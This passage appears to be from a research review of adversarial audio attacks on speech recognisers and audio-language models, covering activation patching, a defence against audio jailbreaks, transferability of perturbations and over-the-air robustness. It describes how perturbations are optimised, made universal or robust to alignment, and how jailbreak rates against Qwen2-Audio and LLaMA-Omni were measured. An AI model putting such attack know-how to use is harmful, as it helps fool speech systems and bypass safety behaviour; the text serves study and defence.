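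Glazer and colleagues introduced a similar method for the encoder, called the encoder lens. It skips the remaining encoder layers and passes a middle layer's values, after a final normalisation, straight to the decoder. Most of Whisper's first 22 layers gave empty text or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that began like the recording but then diverged from it. In one recording, the speaker says that he needs repose after an agitating day, but the text from layer 26 says that he needs the bathroom. Around layer 30, about 60% of the recordings produced endless repetitions, which disappeared only in the last two layers.

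With Qwen2-Audio, the method produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language. The sentence probably comes from a well-known collection of acted speech, and the model seems to produce it when the input makes no sense. The decoder had never been trained on values from middle layers, so the text reflects partly what the layer contains and partly what the decoder writes when it has little information. Gupta and colleagues' hostile transcripts have the same weakness, because a decoder also produced them from values unlike those of ordinary speech. Any sentence that a lens produces from an adversarial clip needs to be compared with its output for the clean clip and for equally loud random noise.

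### Swapping values between two runs

Activation patching goes further, because it changes the model's values. For an adversarial recording it would work as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean recording x and save the values of one component, such as a layer or a single attention head.
2. Run it on x + δ and note the altered output.
3. Run it on x + δ again, but put the saved clean values in place of that component's own.
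4. See whether the original output returns.

In general, with a for the component's own values and a_ref for the saved ones, the patched values are

ã = (1 − α) · a + α · a_ref

where α = 1 is a full replacement. Setting ã to zero instead is called ablation. If clean values bring the original output back, the component's altered values were necessary for the attack. The opposite patch, which puts altered values into a clean run, tests whether they are sufficient.

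Adversarial audio suits this method unusually well because the clean and perturbed recordings have the same length, so each position in one run corresponds to the same moment in the other. In the decoder, this correspondence holds only until the transcripts diverge. After that, the researcher has to force both runs to use the same earlier words, or the patch will mix up different parts of a sentence. The choice of layer and position also matters, as Chen and colleagues' null result for a jailbreak showed.

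Glazer and colleagues used patching on ordinary failures of Whisper, including one in which the decoder repeats a phrase many times. They took 102 recordings that tended to cause this and patched each decoder layer with values from normal speech. Patching the self-attention or feed-forward parts made no measurable difference. Patching cross-attention, through which the decoder takes in the encoder's values, ended the repetition in 76% of cases at layer 23 and in another 13% at layer 18. A single attention head in layer 18, one of 640, suppressed 78% of the repetition. This is strong evidence for localisation, although picking the best of 640 heads tends to overstate its effect, and testing it on a second set of recordings would show by how much.

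The experiment on "white lice" is harder to interpret. For each misheard sentence, the researchers replaced the values of individual components with values from white noise. At least one replacement in Whisper's encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of 153 cases, and at least one in the decoder did so in 126. The researchers conclude that the encoder already contains expectations about wording. That may be true, and their other probes support it, since the last encoder layer could separate categories such as fruits and clothing with an average accuracy of 86%.

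But the patching counts appear to include any case in which at least one of many patches worked. An encoder with 32 layers of two parts each allows 64 patches. If each patch had an independent 3% chance of flipping the word back by accident, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.97⁶⁴ ≈ 86% of cases, close to the 85% observed. Real patches are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Applying the same patches to sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly would show how often they change a word by accident.

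Glazer and colleagues show that the methods work on speech recognisers and that at least one failure has a small, identifiable location. They did not test adversarial recordings, and an adversarial perturbation may not act through a similarly small part of the network. Whisper falls into repetition without being attacked, through parts that behave in much the same way each time, whereas an optimiser can use any part of the network that helps.

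### A defence built on patching

Djanibekov and colleagues patched the activations of attacked models to stop jailbreaks rather than explain them. They generated 738 recordings of 246 harmful requests in three synthetic voices, then added a perturbation to each with a limit of 0.05, five times the limit in Chen and colleagues' audit. The attacks succeeded on 79.5% of the recordings for Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% for LLaMA-Omni. Both rates were 0% for clean recordings and for recordings with uniform random noise.

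That zero depends on how the answers are counted. Chen and colleagues used different requests, had a language model judge the answers, and found that LLaMA-Omni complied with 41% of clean harmful requests. Djanibekov and colleagues searched the answers for set phrases, such as an opening "Sure" or an apology, which counts a meaningless answer as safe.

They chose which units to change by measuring how much each one moved. For unit i in layer l, with L positions in the recording,

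ΔA = (1/L) Σ |A(xₙ + δₙ) − A(xₙ)|

where A is the unit's activation and the sum runs over all positions n. They ranked the units by ΔA and took the top share, from 0.1% to 20%, either in the audio encoder or in the language model. Then they replaced those units' values with the ones from the clean recording, set them to zero, or added 1 to each.

The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio. Usefulness is a language model's rating, from 1 to 10, of answers to ordinary questions about sounds. The last column gives word errors on clearly read speech.

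| Intervention | Attack's success rate | Usefulness | Word errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.5% | 6.77 | 2.6% |
| Denoising the recording | 0.8% | 6.28 | 3.4% |
| Adding weak white noise | 2.4% | 5.96 | 7.3% |
| Encoder: clean values in 10% of units | 0.1% | 6.41 | 2.9% |
| Encoder: zero in 1% of units | 0.4% | 6.49 | not reported |
| Encoder: adding 1 to 0.1% of units | 0% | 5.97 | 85.9% |
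| Language model: clean values in 5% of units | 3.7% | 6.80 | 3.2% |
| Language model: clean values in 20% of units | 0.9% | 6.83 | 3.7% |
| Language model: zero in 5% of units | 39.8% | 6.63 | not reported |

Patching in the encoder left only one successful attack out of 738, with a small loss of usefulness. With patching in the language model, slightly more attacks succeeded, but there was no measurable loss of usefulness, and word errors rose by about half a point to a point. The method needs about three times as many runs of the model, plus the computation for denoising.

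However, the columns describe different systems. For the success rates, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the true clean recording, which a defender would not have. For usefulness and word errors, they took them from a denoised version of the incoming sound. They did this to keep the denoiser's effects out of the security test, but it means they did not test the security of the version someone would deploy, which uses the denoised values. That version would probably stop most of these attacks, because denoising alone reduced the success rate to 0.8%. The attacker also made all the attacks in advance, without allowing for the defence.

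### What a working repair proves

Djanibekov and colleagues hypothesized that attacks exploit specific neurons that are highly sensitive to noise. Their defence works in the tests, but this does not seem to confirm the hypothesis, because almost everything they tried stopped the attack, including white noise, zeros and a constant added to one encoder unit in a thousand. Adding the constant blocked every attack but made the model wrong on 86% of words. A perturbation that so many kinds of damage can stop is fragile, so its failure after one particular change is weak evidence that the change affected the mechanism behind the attack. Deleting frequency bands had the same problem in Chen and colleagues' audit.

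Replacing units with a high ΔA gave the same protection as replacing a larger number of randomly chosen units. This comparison is the most relevant to the hypothesis, and it shows that the ranking contains information. But some advantage is almost guaranteed. Replacing a unit that δ barely changed has almost no effect, so replacing the units that changed most undoes more of the perturbation's effect per unit. If every unit in the encoder is replaced, the rest of the model runs exactly as it would on the clean recording, and the attack must fail whatever its mechanism.

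ΔA also measures how far a unit moves, regardless of whether the answer depends on it, so a unit with naturally large values will rank high even if nothing later uses it. Random noise of the same level would be a useful control, since it also moved units but never produced a jailbreak. Units that move far under δ but not under random noise would be better candidates for causing the jailbreak than units selected only for moving far under δ.

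In the language model, the repair could also succeed by copying the clean run's refusal. The late layers of that run hold values that are about to produce the refusal, so copying them into the attacked run may produce a refusal there too, regardless of where or how the attack acted. To check this, a researcher could take the replacement values from a different harmful request that the model also refused. If the attack failed just as often, the patch would be supplying a general refusal instead of undoing this particular perturbation.

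Replacing 5% of the language model's units with clean values cut the success rate to 3.7%, while setting the same share to zero cut it only to 39.8%. So the new values matter, at least in the language model. The reverse experiment, putting the attacked values of the same few units into a run on the clean recording, is missing. If the model then complied, those units would be sufficient for the jailbreak. Changing units is much less likely to cause a jailbreak by accident than to stop one. To count as a weakness of the model, the set of units would also have to stay roughly the same across recordings. The defence works even if every attack uses different units, because it compares the two versions of each incoming recording.

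### Splitting activations into features

All of these interventions treat single units, heads or layers as the parts of the model. If the model stores features in overlapping directions, as the theory of superposition holds, those may be the wrong parts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find better ones. It is a small network that turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as x̂. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual training loss:

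loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity. With λ = 0.1, switching on a feature at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the second term, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. The paper applied the method to encoders used in audio generators and compression systems, with 4 to 256 times as many features as input dimensions.

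In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper and of HuBERT, another speech model. Some of the features responded to particular sounds, such as laughter, whispering or background noise. The researchers also tested the features by changing their strength, which reduced Whisper's false detections of speech by 70% with almost no increase in word errors.

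When Aparin and colleagues repeated the autoencoder training with a different random seed, just over half the features reappeared, so a feature that explains an attack in one autoencoder might have no counterpart in another. They also had to remove 19% to 27% of the features to erase a concept. They regard this as a good separation of concepts, but an explanation of an attack that involved a fifth of all features would be hard to follow.

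A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applied sparse autoencoders to adversarial audio. Such a study would not be difficult to set up. Researchers could run Whisper on a clean clip, an adversarial version of it, and a version with random noise as loud as the adversarial perturbation, then list the features that change only in the adversarial version. Resetting those features to their clean values in the adversarial clip should restore the original words, and switching them on in the clean clip should produce at least part of the attacker's text.

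The autoencoder could miss the attack. It learns its features from ordinary recordings, and an optimised perturbation may move the activations in directions that ordinary recordings rarely use. The reconstruction x̂ would then leave out the changes that produce the attacker's words. The first check would be to run the rest of the model on x̂ instead of the original activations x and see whether it still outputs those words. If it does not, either the features have missed the attack or the attack was too fragile to survive the reconstruction error. Adding an error of the same size to x in a random direction would help to tell these apart.

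## Why perturbations transfer between some models and not others

Comparing models gives evidence about why perturbations work that studying a single network cannot. Suppose a perturbation δ, made against one recogniser, also makes a separately trained recogniser output the attacker's sentence. The attacker's search never used the second model, so δ must exploit something the two models share, most likely a pattern in their training data. If δ exploits a quirk specific to the first network, it should fail on the second.

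Failure to transfer is weaker evidence about whether two models share a pattern than success is. A perturbation may use a shared pattern and still fail because it only just crossed the first model's decision boundary, or because producing a whole target sentence requires too many parts of the output to be right at once. Success is also ambiguous if one model was trained starting from the other's weights, since it would then share that model's accidental quirks too.

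### Rebuilding a small recogniser part by part

Targeted attacks often transfer between image classifiers but rarely between speech recognisers, even when the recognisers are trained identically. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022). They began with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at zero whichever part they changed, so they built a recogniser simple enough for some attacks to transfer. It had about 250,000 parameters and transcribed one-second recordings of the numbers one to nine. It computed cepstral coefficients for each frame, passed them through a recurrent network and assigned a letter to each frame.

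The researchers trained five copies of a model with the same data, settings and random seed, so the copies presumably differed only because of rounding in parallel computation. They attacked each copy, trying to make it mistake every number for every other number. They set no limit ε on the size of the perturbation and kept only attacks that made the attacked copy more than 99% confident of the wrong number. They counted an attack as transferring if another copy output the same wrong number. The researchers then changed one part of the model's design, trained five new copies and repeated the test.

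| Version of the recogniser | Transfer rate | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 42% | |
| Input: images of handwritten numbers instead of sound | 19% | −23 |
| Learned layers instead of cepstral coefficients | 60% | +18 |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% | +46 |
| One label per recording instead of a letter per frame | 99% | +57 |
| Vocabulary of 30 words instead of 9 | 19% | −23 |
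| Four numbers per recording instead of one | 4% | −38 |

The drop for longer sequences is about what we would expect if each word transferred independently. If one word transfers with probability p, a target of n words transfers with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.42 and four words, that is 0.42⁴ ≈ 3%, close to the observed 4% (assuming that the attacks changed all four words). The same reasoning applies to letters. The numbers one to nine have four letters on average, so a rate of 42% per word corresponds to about 81% per letter, and a sentence of 40 letters would transfer about once in 6,000 attempts. Two models could therefore share most of their weaknesses even if the observed transfer rate for whole sentences is zero.

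This calculation can't be the whole explanation. Without the recurrent network, the rate of 88% corresponds to 97% per letter, which predicts a rate of about 28% for 40 letters. But when Abdullah and colleagues trained full-size recognisers without recurrent layers on about 1,000 hours of read speech, no attack transferred between them. Something else about full-size models, perhaps a larger vocabulary or greater complexity, must lower the rate. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the near-zero rates of earlier work to the six factors, but they measured those factors only in the small recogniser, so it is unclear how much each one matters in a large model.

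The 19% result for images comes from images processed as if they were sound. The researchers cut each image into rows of pixels, joined the rows into one long signal and computed cepstral coefficients from it. When they attacked an ordinary image classifier of similar size, every attack transferred, so the 19% doesn't show that attacks on images are harder to transfer.

One suggested explanation for the role of the cepstral coefficients is that their fixed filters smooth the input and so make the model more robust. In the version without these coefficients, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 rounds of the attacker's search to 57% after 500, whereas in the original design it stayed constant. We would also expect the rate to fall during the search if the perturbation δ were becoming too specific to the attacked model.

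### Perturbations fitted too closely to one model

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already argued that such overfitting is the main obstacle to transfer. For a concurrent survey led by Abdullah, researchers had made more than 17,000 adversarial recordings against one DeepSpeech model and found that none worked on nine others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues dispute that survey's conclusion. They think the perturbations were too specific to the model they were made on, and that a perturbation's robustness matters more for transfer than the similarity of the models.

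To test this, they used the same kind of gradient attack but added methods that make a perturbation withstand noise, and confined it to 200 to 4,000 Hz. They chose ten everyday commands as targets and started from a two-second clip of a song. For each command, they saved 150 versions during one long search. Five commands transferred to at least one other recogniser:

| Target phrase | Versions that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also on Microsoft's speech service |
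| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |

For the other five commands, the recognisers output at most fragments, such as "one one" for "call nine one one". The counts in the table also overstate the evidence, because the 150 versions are successive stages of one search on one clip. A better summary is that five of ten attacks transferred. The criterion was also generous, because a version counted as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or the Microsoft service's top five.

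The bigger problem is that the perturbation was loud. The song was only about 4 to 12 dB stronger, so the perturbation had between 6% and 40% of the song's power. At that level, δ might contain rough versions of the speech sounds in the command, which any good recogniser should transcribe. The table gives this explanation some support. "Turn off the light" worked on Microsoft's service in 87 of 92 cases but never on the next version of DeepSpeech, which is presumably more similar to the source model. That would make sense if Microsoft's service were better at recognising distorted speech.

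Chen, Zhang and colleagues also compared how DeepSpeech spread the letters of "weather" over time in adversarial clips and in synthesised speech. The timing in one- and two-second adversarial clips was closer to that of synthesised speech than the timing in four-second clips, and two-second clips gave the best results overall. They conclude that timing may affect transfer. If it does, the reason may be that the more transferable perturbations resemble real speech. Playing δ alone to listeners, as Schönherr and colleagues did, would help to settle whether they do.

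Overfitting probably prevents some transfer. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations only just work on the attacked model, so a slightly different decision boundary in another model can easily make them fail. But Abdullah and colleagues' results with small recognisers are evidence that overfitting is not the only obstacle. Their attacks had no size limit and left the attacked copy more than 99% confident, yet most failed on nearly identical copies.

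### Whole sentences that did transfer

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found quiet perturbations that transferred to other recognisers, making them output much of a chosen sentence. The vulnerable recognisers had learned in two stages. First, in self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from speech without transcripts, typically by predicting hidden parts of the recording. Engineers then fine-tune it on transcribed speech. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT are models of this kind, as are Data2Vec and WavLM, which differ mainly in what they predict during pretraining.

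Olivier and colleagues took 85 recordings of three to seven seconds from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They gave each one an unrelated target of similar length, such as "he had hardly the strength to stammer". They limited ε to 0.015, which left the speech about 30 dB stronger than the perturbation, or 1,000 times its power. To guard against overfitting, they optimised δ on Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT together, randomly switched off some of the models' units during the search (a technique called dropout), and kept the version of δ that worked best on a third model.

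They scored the results by words, with the formula

score = max(1 − word error rate against the target, 0)

so a recogniser that gets four words of an eight-word target right, and adds no others, scores 50%. This is more lenient than the success rate used for most other attacks, which counts only complete targets. The table shows a selection of the recognisers they attacked without using them in the search.

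| Recogniser | Speech used in self-supervised pretraining | Score for the attacker's text | Errors in the original text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT, extra large | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec, large | 960 hours of audiobooks | 66% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2, base | 960 hours of audiobooks | 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM, base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2, large | Common Voice only | 19.7% | 100% |
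| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | None | 6.5% | 91% |

The last two recognisers were trained on the same 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks as most of the vulnerable ones, but the attacker's text hardly appeared in their output. Training on the same data is therefore not enough for targeted transfer. The perturbations still ruined most of their transcripts, so the recognisers seem to share a general sensitivity to these perturbations, even where they output different words in response.

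The difference persisted with louder perturbations. Raising ε to 0.04 increased the scores of most pretrained models, by a median of 10 points, but lowered those of all four models without self-supervised pretraining. The score for Speech2Text, for example, dropped from 7.3% to 2.3%. If δ transferred poorly to these four models only because it barely crossed a decision boundary, a larger ε should have raised their scores too.

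Some of the recognisers use a separate language model to choose between likely word sequences, and adding one raised the attacker's score by 8 to 17 points. The attacker's target texts were real English sentences, so the language model could correct small errors in their transcripts, just as it does for ordinary speech.

### Evidence that pretraining matters

The recognisers in that test also differed in architecture and accuracy, so Olivier and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They used only Wav2Vec2 models, in two sizes and with 60,000 hours of pretraining audio, 960 hours or none. This time, they made each perturbation on a single model with 1,000 rounds of search and scored the output by characters instead of words.

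Perturbations made on well-trained pretrained models scored 25% to 47% on other pretrained models but only 7% to 11% on models without pretraining. Perturbations made on models without pretraining scored 2% to 4% on pretrained models. Between the two models without pretraining, the scores were 19% and 23%.

Two unrelated English sentences score about 15% to 20% by this measure because they share letters, so the results for models without pretraining are close to or below what we might see without an attack. Attacks did transfer between pretrained models, but only modestly, since the same attacks scored between 0% and 11% at word level. The much higher scores in the main test required the longer search on several models. The comparison is good evidence about what affects transfer, but it doesn't show that attacking one pretrained model is enough to make another output a full sentence.

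The attacked model does not have to be accurate to be vulnerable. The researchers tested this because accuracy could have explained the difference. Their models without pretraining got 9% to 11% of words wrong on clean speech, although other researchers had reached 3% with the larger version. They added pretrained models fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of transcribed speech, which had error rates of 24.5% and 11.1%, and both were still vulnerable, with scores of 37% to 43%. However, perturbations made on these two models transferred poorly to the larger pretrained ones, which suggests that the attacker needs an accurate model to build δ on.

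The researchers also tested the role of overfitting. In one example they plotted, the attack without dropout made faster progress on the model it was optimising against but transferred much worse. Even with dropout, the attack did not transfer to a model without pretraining. Avoiding overfitting therefore seems necessary for this kind of transfer, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues would expect, but it is not sufficient.

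Olivier and colleagues also call pretraining necessary for transfer. That holds for the quiet perturbations and the models they compared, but the loud perturbations that Chen, Zhang and colleagues made on DeepSpeech transferred without pretraining.

### Shared features and precise targets

Olivier and colleagues explain their results through non-robust features, the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. An attack transfers if the second model has learned the features that δ manipulates. A more precise target requires the attacker to manipulate more features, so the two models must share more of them for the attack to transfer.

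Two experiments tested the part about precision. The first attacked one CIFAR-10 image classifier and tried the result on another, specifying the first k labels in order rather than only the most likely one. For k = 1, more than 30% of attacks transferred. As k grew, the score on the second model fell towards 10%, which is chance level, while the score on the attacked model stayed above 95%. The second experiment used an easier target for speech, adding the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. Across five small recognisers that differed only in their random seed, the attack transferred in 18% of cases on average, compared with 0% for whole sentences in Abdullah's earlier tests.

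The speech comparison is less controlled than the image one because the earlier tests used a different architecture. Attacking the same five recognisers with whole sentences would have isolated the effect of the target. Still, the result agrees with those for the number recognisers, where larger vocabularies and longer sequences reduced transfer and a single label made it almost certain. Abdullah and colleagues point out that targeted attacks do transfer between models that identify a speaker from any words, which also output no sequence.

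The other part of the explanation is that pretraining makes models learn more of the same features. Speech contains so much duplicate information that people can understand it even when most frequencies are missing. Two recognisers that learn only to transcribe can therefore rely on different cues. Pretraining, in which a model predicts hidden parts of a recording, should require nearly all the cues, so pretrained models should end up more alike. This is plausible, but Olivier and colleagues did not measure how much the features overlap, which they considered difficult to do.

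Their own results show that feature overlap alone doesn't explain transfer. Perturbations made on the large HuBERT scored 72% on the large Wav2Vec2 with the same pretraining data, but only 49% in the opposite direction, even though the number of features the two models share is the same either way. The difference could arise if most of HuBERT's features also exist in Wav2Vec2 while Wav2Vec2 has many others of its own, or if HuBERT's gradients are more useful to the attacker.

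### One perturbation for many recordings

A perturbation can also generalise across recordings. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* describes a single δ of about nine seconds that spoils the transcripts of most recordings. To make it, the researchers went through 5,000 training recordings one at a time. Whenever DeepSpeech still transcribed a recording well enough, they added to δ the smallest change they could find that spoiled the transcript, then cut δ back to its limit. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the transcript by more than half its length in characters.

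At an average level of −32 dB relative to the speech, δ succeeded on 89.5% of the training recordings and 89.1% of new ones. It had therefore not overfitted to the recordings. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* also reports a test on a recogniser with a different architecture, based on WaveNet:

| Perturbation level | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on the WaveNet recogniser |
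| --- | --- | --- |
| −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
| −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

The comparison with random noise covered only DeepSpeech, so it is unclear how many of the WaveNet failures came from the pattern in δ and how many would have occurred with any noise at that level.

A universal perturbation cannot depend on how its waves line up with one particular voice. As before, let S be the Fourier value of the speech at one frequency and D that of the perturbation. If their relative phase is random, the average change in log power is

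0, where |D| < |S|

log(|D|² / |S|²), where |D| > |S|

Where the speech is louder than the perturbation δ, δ raises the log power in some recordings and lowers it in others, so it should have little more effect than noise. Where δ is louder, it changes the log power in a predictable direction. DeepSpeech pools neighbouring frequencies before taking the logarithm, but this makes little difference when δ is much weaker than the speech. A universal perturbation therefore probably acts mainly in pauses and quiet frequency bands. Researchers could test this by removing δ wherever the speech is louder and checking whether the transcripts are still wrong.

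*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* interprets the result as evidence that the boundaries between DeepSpeech's outputs have a similar shape around many recordings. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020) reports that universal perturbations also exist for a model that identifies speakers. Both findings make it unlikely that adversarial examples depend only on peculiarities of single recordings. They are weaker evidence against accidents of training as a cause, because one network could have the same accidental weakness for every recording.

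### Fine-tuned copies of public models

Many organisations take a public recogniser, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the resulting weights private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbations made on the public model still work on the private one. They fine-tuned four recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The attacks were untargeted and kept the speech at least 27 dB stronger than the perturbation.

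The attacks raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, leaving most transcripts useless. They were even more effective on the public models they had been made on, where the rates in the paper average about 136%.

Fine-tuning Whisper and Wav2Vec2 models on more data hardly protected them from attack. When the training data, Polish parliamentary speech, increased from 30 to 1,000 hours, the error rate under attack fell by only four or five points, to about 82%. Nafez and colleagues take this to mean that the vulnerability is fundamental and does not result from too little data.

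The effect survives a large change in training data, but the fine-tuned models started from the public model's weights, so they could have inherited a quirk of that particular network as well as any general pattern. Experiments by Olivier and colleagues suggest that inherited weights matter a great deal. They attacked a Wav2Vec2 model fine-tuned on one hour of speech. Perturbations made on a model that had started from the same pretrained weights scored 81% at the character level, while those made on a larger, separately pretrained model scored 41%. Olivier and colleagues rightly did not count an attack as transfer when both models had the same pretrained weights.

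The defence that Nafez and colleagues propose gives some further evidence. Part of it fine-tunes the private model on adversarial examples made against the fixed public model. For one Whisper model in Polish, this reduced the error rate under the public model's perturbations from 86.7% to 22.4%. The researchers then considered an attacker who knows the defence, applies it to the same public model with different recordings, and uses the resulting model to make perturbations. These perturbations raised the error rate to 57.6%. The full defence, which also trains on perturbations made with both models' gradients, reduced this rate to 44.1%.

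Removing the weaknesses found through the public model therefore left other weaknesses, which two separately defended copies still shared. These can't come from the fine-tuning recordings alone, since the two copies were fine-tuned on different recordings. They may come from the shared starting weights, from the defence itself, or from something that most speech recognisers learn.

Even untargeted attacks sometimes fail to transfer between models with separate weights. Xie and colleagues' attack, for example, failed when moved from wav2vec 2.0 to a small Whisper model. Chen and colleagues' jailbreak perturbations also failed to transfer between audio-language models, but one attack on two models is too little evidence to tell whether this is typical.

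### Separating data, weights and training objective

The transfer results are best explained by speech containing many exploitable patterns, with training determining which ones a model uses. Quiet perturbations produced much of the attacker's text on models with separate weights, which counts against the view that every adversarial perturbation exploits an accident of one network. Networks trained on the same recordings often didn't respond to a perturbation with the same words, which counts against the view that training data alone determines the patterns a model uses. Self-supervised models seem to share more of these patterns. The number of shared patterns an attack needs depends on its target, and an attack that overfits to one model may fail on another even when both use the right patterns.

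The main weakness of this explanation is that existing comparisons change several things at once. A decisive experiment would use a single architecture and vary the starting weights, the recordings and the training objective separately. The explanations predict different results for targeted attacks between such models:

| Pair of recognisers | If δ exploits accidents of one network | If δ exploits patterns specific to the recordings | If δ exploits features that self-supervision makes models share |
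| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-supervised, separate weights, same recordings | No transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Self-supervised, separate weights, different recordings | No transfer | Little transfer | Transfer |
| Transcripts only, separate weights, same recordings | No transfer | Transfer | Little transfer |
| Transcripts only, inherited weights, different recordings | Transfer | Little transfer | Little transfer |

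The results so far fit the last column best, but not perfectly. The Wav2Vec2 model pretrained only on Common Voice scored 19.7%, well below models pretrained on audiobooks, so the choice of pretraining recordings probably matters too.

A test of transfer would need recognisers with similar accuracy, and attacks with the same loudness and the same precautions against overfitting. The targets should range from one added word to a full sentence, because a test with only sentences could show no transfer between any pair of models. Random noise as loud as δ would show how many errors occur without any adversarial pattern.

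Researchers should also measure directly how much the models have in common. They could fit a linear map from one model's internal values to another's on ordinary speech, then test how accurately it predicts the second model's values on new recordings. If Olivier and colleagues are right, attacks should transfer best between models with the most accurate maps, even among models with the same accuracy and training data. Fitting the map in both directions could also help explain why HuBERT's perturbations work better on Wav2Vec2 than Wav2Vec2's do on HuBERT.

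## What the missing explanation costs attackers and defenders

An attacker doesn't have to know why a perturbation works, as long as they can try it on the target model and adjust it. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren et al., 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, describes iterative attacks as a loop of small corrections that ends when the model gives the output the attacker wants. The resulting perturbation works on one model under the conditions of the search. The attacker can't tell from this loop whether it will still work after a loudspeaker plays it, a codec compresses it, or the owner updates the model.

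### What the search leaves unpredictable

Attackers often can't predict how hard a model will be to attack. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tests the same attacks on seven recognisers trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks, although one used transcripts for only 100 of those hours. The table gives the results of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 100 recordings. A lower number in the last column means a noisier clip.

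| Recogniser | Word errors on clean speech | Attack's success rate | Speech level above perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, encoder and decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM, encoder only | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, encoder only | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB |
| Wav2Vec2 base, 100 hours of transcripts | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB |
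| Wav2Vec2 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB |
| Wav2Vec2 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB |

Under the targeted attack, the two LSTMs were the hardest models to fool, but under an untargeted gradient attack, the transformers were harder to fool than the LSTMs. Olivier and Raj call this inconsistency "harder to explain". According to the linear theory, LSTMs are nearly linear and therefore easy to attack, which fits the untargeted result but not the targeted one.

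Changing the file or the model after the search adds more uncertainty. MP3 compression, for example, disables Carlini and Wagner's perturbations unless the attacker makes them louder. Targeted attacks rarely transfer even between identically trained recognisers, so retraining a model from scratch may disable an attack by accident. A lighter update such as fine-tuning may not disable it, since perturbations made on public models still ruined the transcripts of fine-tuned copies.

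### A twentieth of a second of silence

Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, traced part of this fragility to the clips' sensitivity to added silence. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech to make four adversarial clips whose transcripts matched the targets exactly. When they put up to 800 samples of silence (a twentieth of a second) in front of each clip, the transcripts differed from the targets by up to 30 characters.

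DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples. The silence delays the speech and the perturbation together, so they stay aligned with each other, but the frame boundaries fall in new places. The search had used only one alignment with the frames, and δ had become too specific to it. If this explanation is right, a shift of exactly one frame step should not harm the attack. Dörr and colleagues saw the expected pattern in Qin and colleagues' clips for Lingvo, where the errors rose and fell with a period of 512 samples, Lingvo's frame step.

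An attacker who plays a clip over the air cannot control the alignment. Sound travels about 2.1 cm during one sample, so moving the microphone by a hand's breadth changes the alignment. Dörr and colleagues therefore varied the alignment during the search. Three of the four new clips produced the exact target at every offset tested, and the fourth was wrong by at most one character.

They also played each clip 20 times through a loudspeaker 10 cm from a microphone. The table gives the average number of character errors against the target.

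| Target phrase | Length in characters | Ordinary search | Search with varied alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the shop is closed on mondays | 29 | 28.0 | 17.6 |
| even coming down on the train together she wrote me | 51 | 35.3 | 29.6 |
| i'm going away he said | 22 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| it must have fallen while i was sitting over there | 50 | 30.3 | 24.7 |

Dörr and colleagues call this a significant improvement in all four cases, but in the third it is only 0.3 characters. Even the improved clips had errors equal to 49% to 86% of the target's length. DeepSpeech was partly responsible, because its errors on the unaltered recordings, played in the same way, were 25% to 56% of their length.

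Understanding the frame boundaries thus almost eliminated one cause of failure, but others remained, such as echoes, background noise and the limits of the loudspeaker. The explanation also covered only the front end and the search, and did not show why a particular δ makes DeepSpeech output a sentence about a shop.

### A detector based on timing

Defenders often start from something that adversarial recordings have in common. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, observed that a recogniser transcribes the first half of an ordinary recording much as it transcribes that half within the whole. They expected a perturbation to disturb this consistency, and built a detector on it:

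1. Transcribe the whole recording and keep the first part of the text.
2. Cut the recording after a fraction k of its length and transcribe only that piece.
3. Count the word errors between the two texts.
4. Flag the recording if there are too many.

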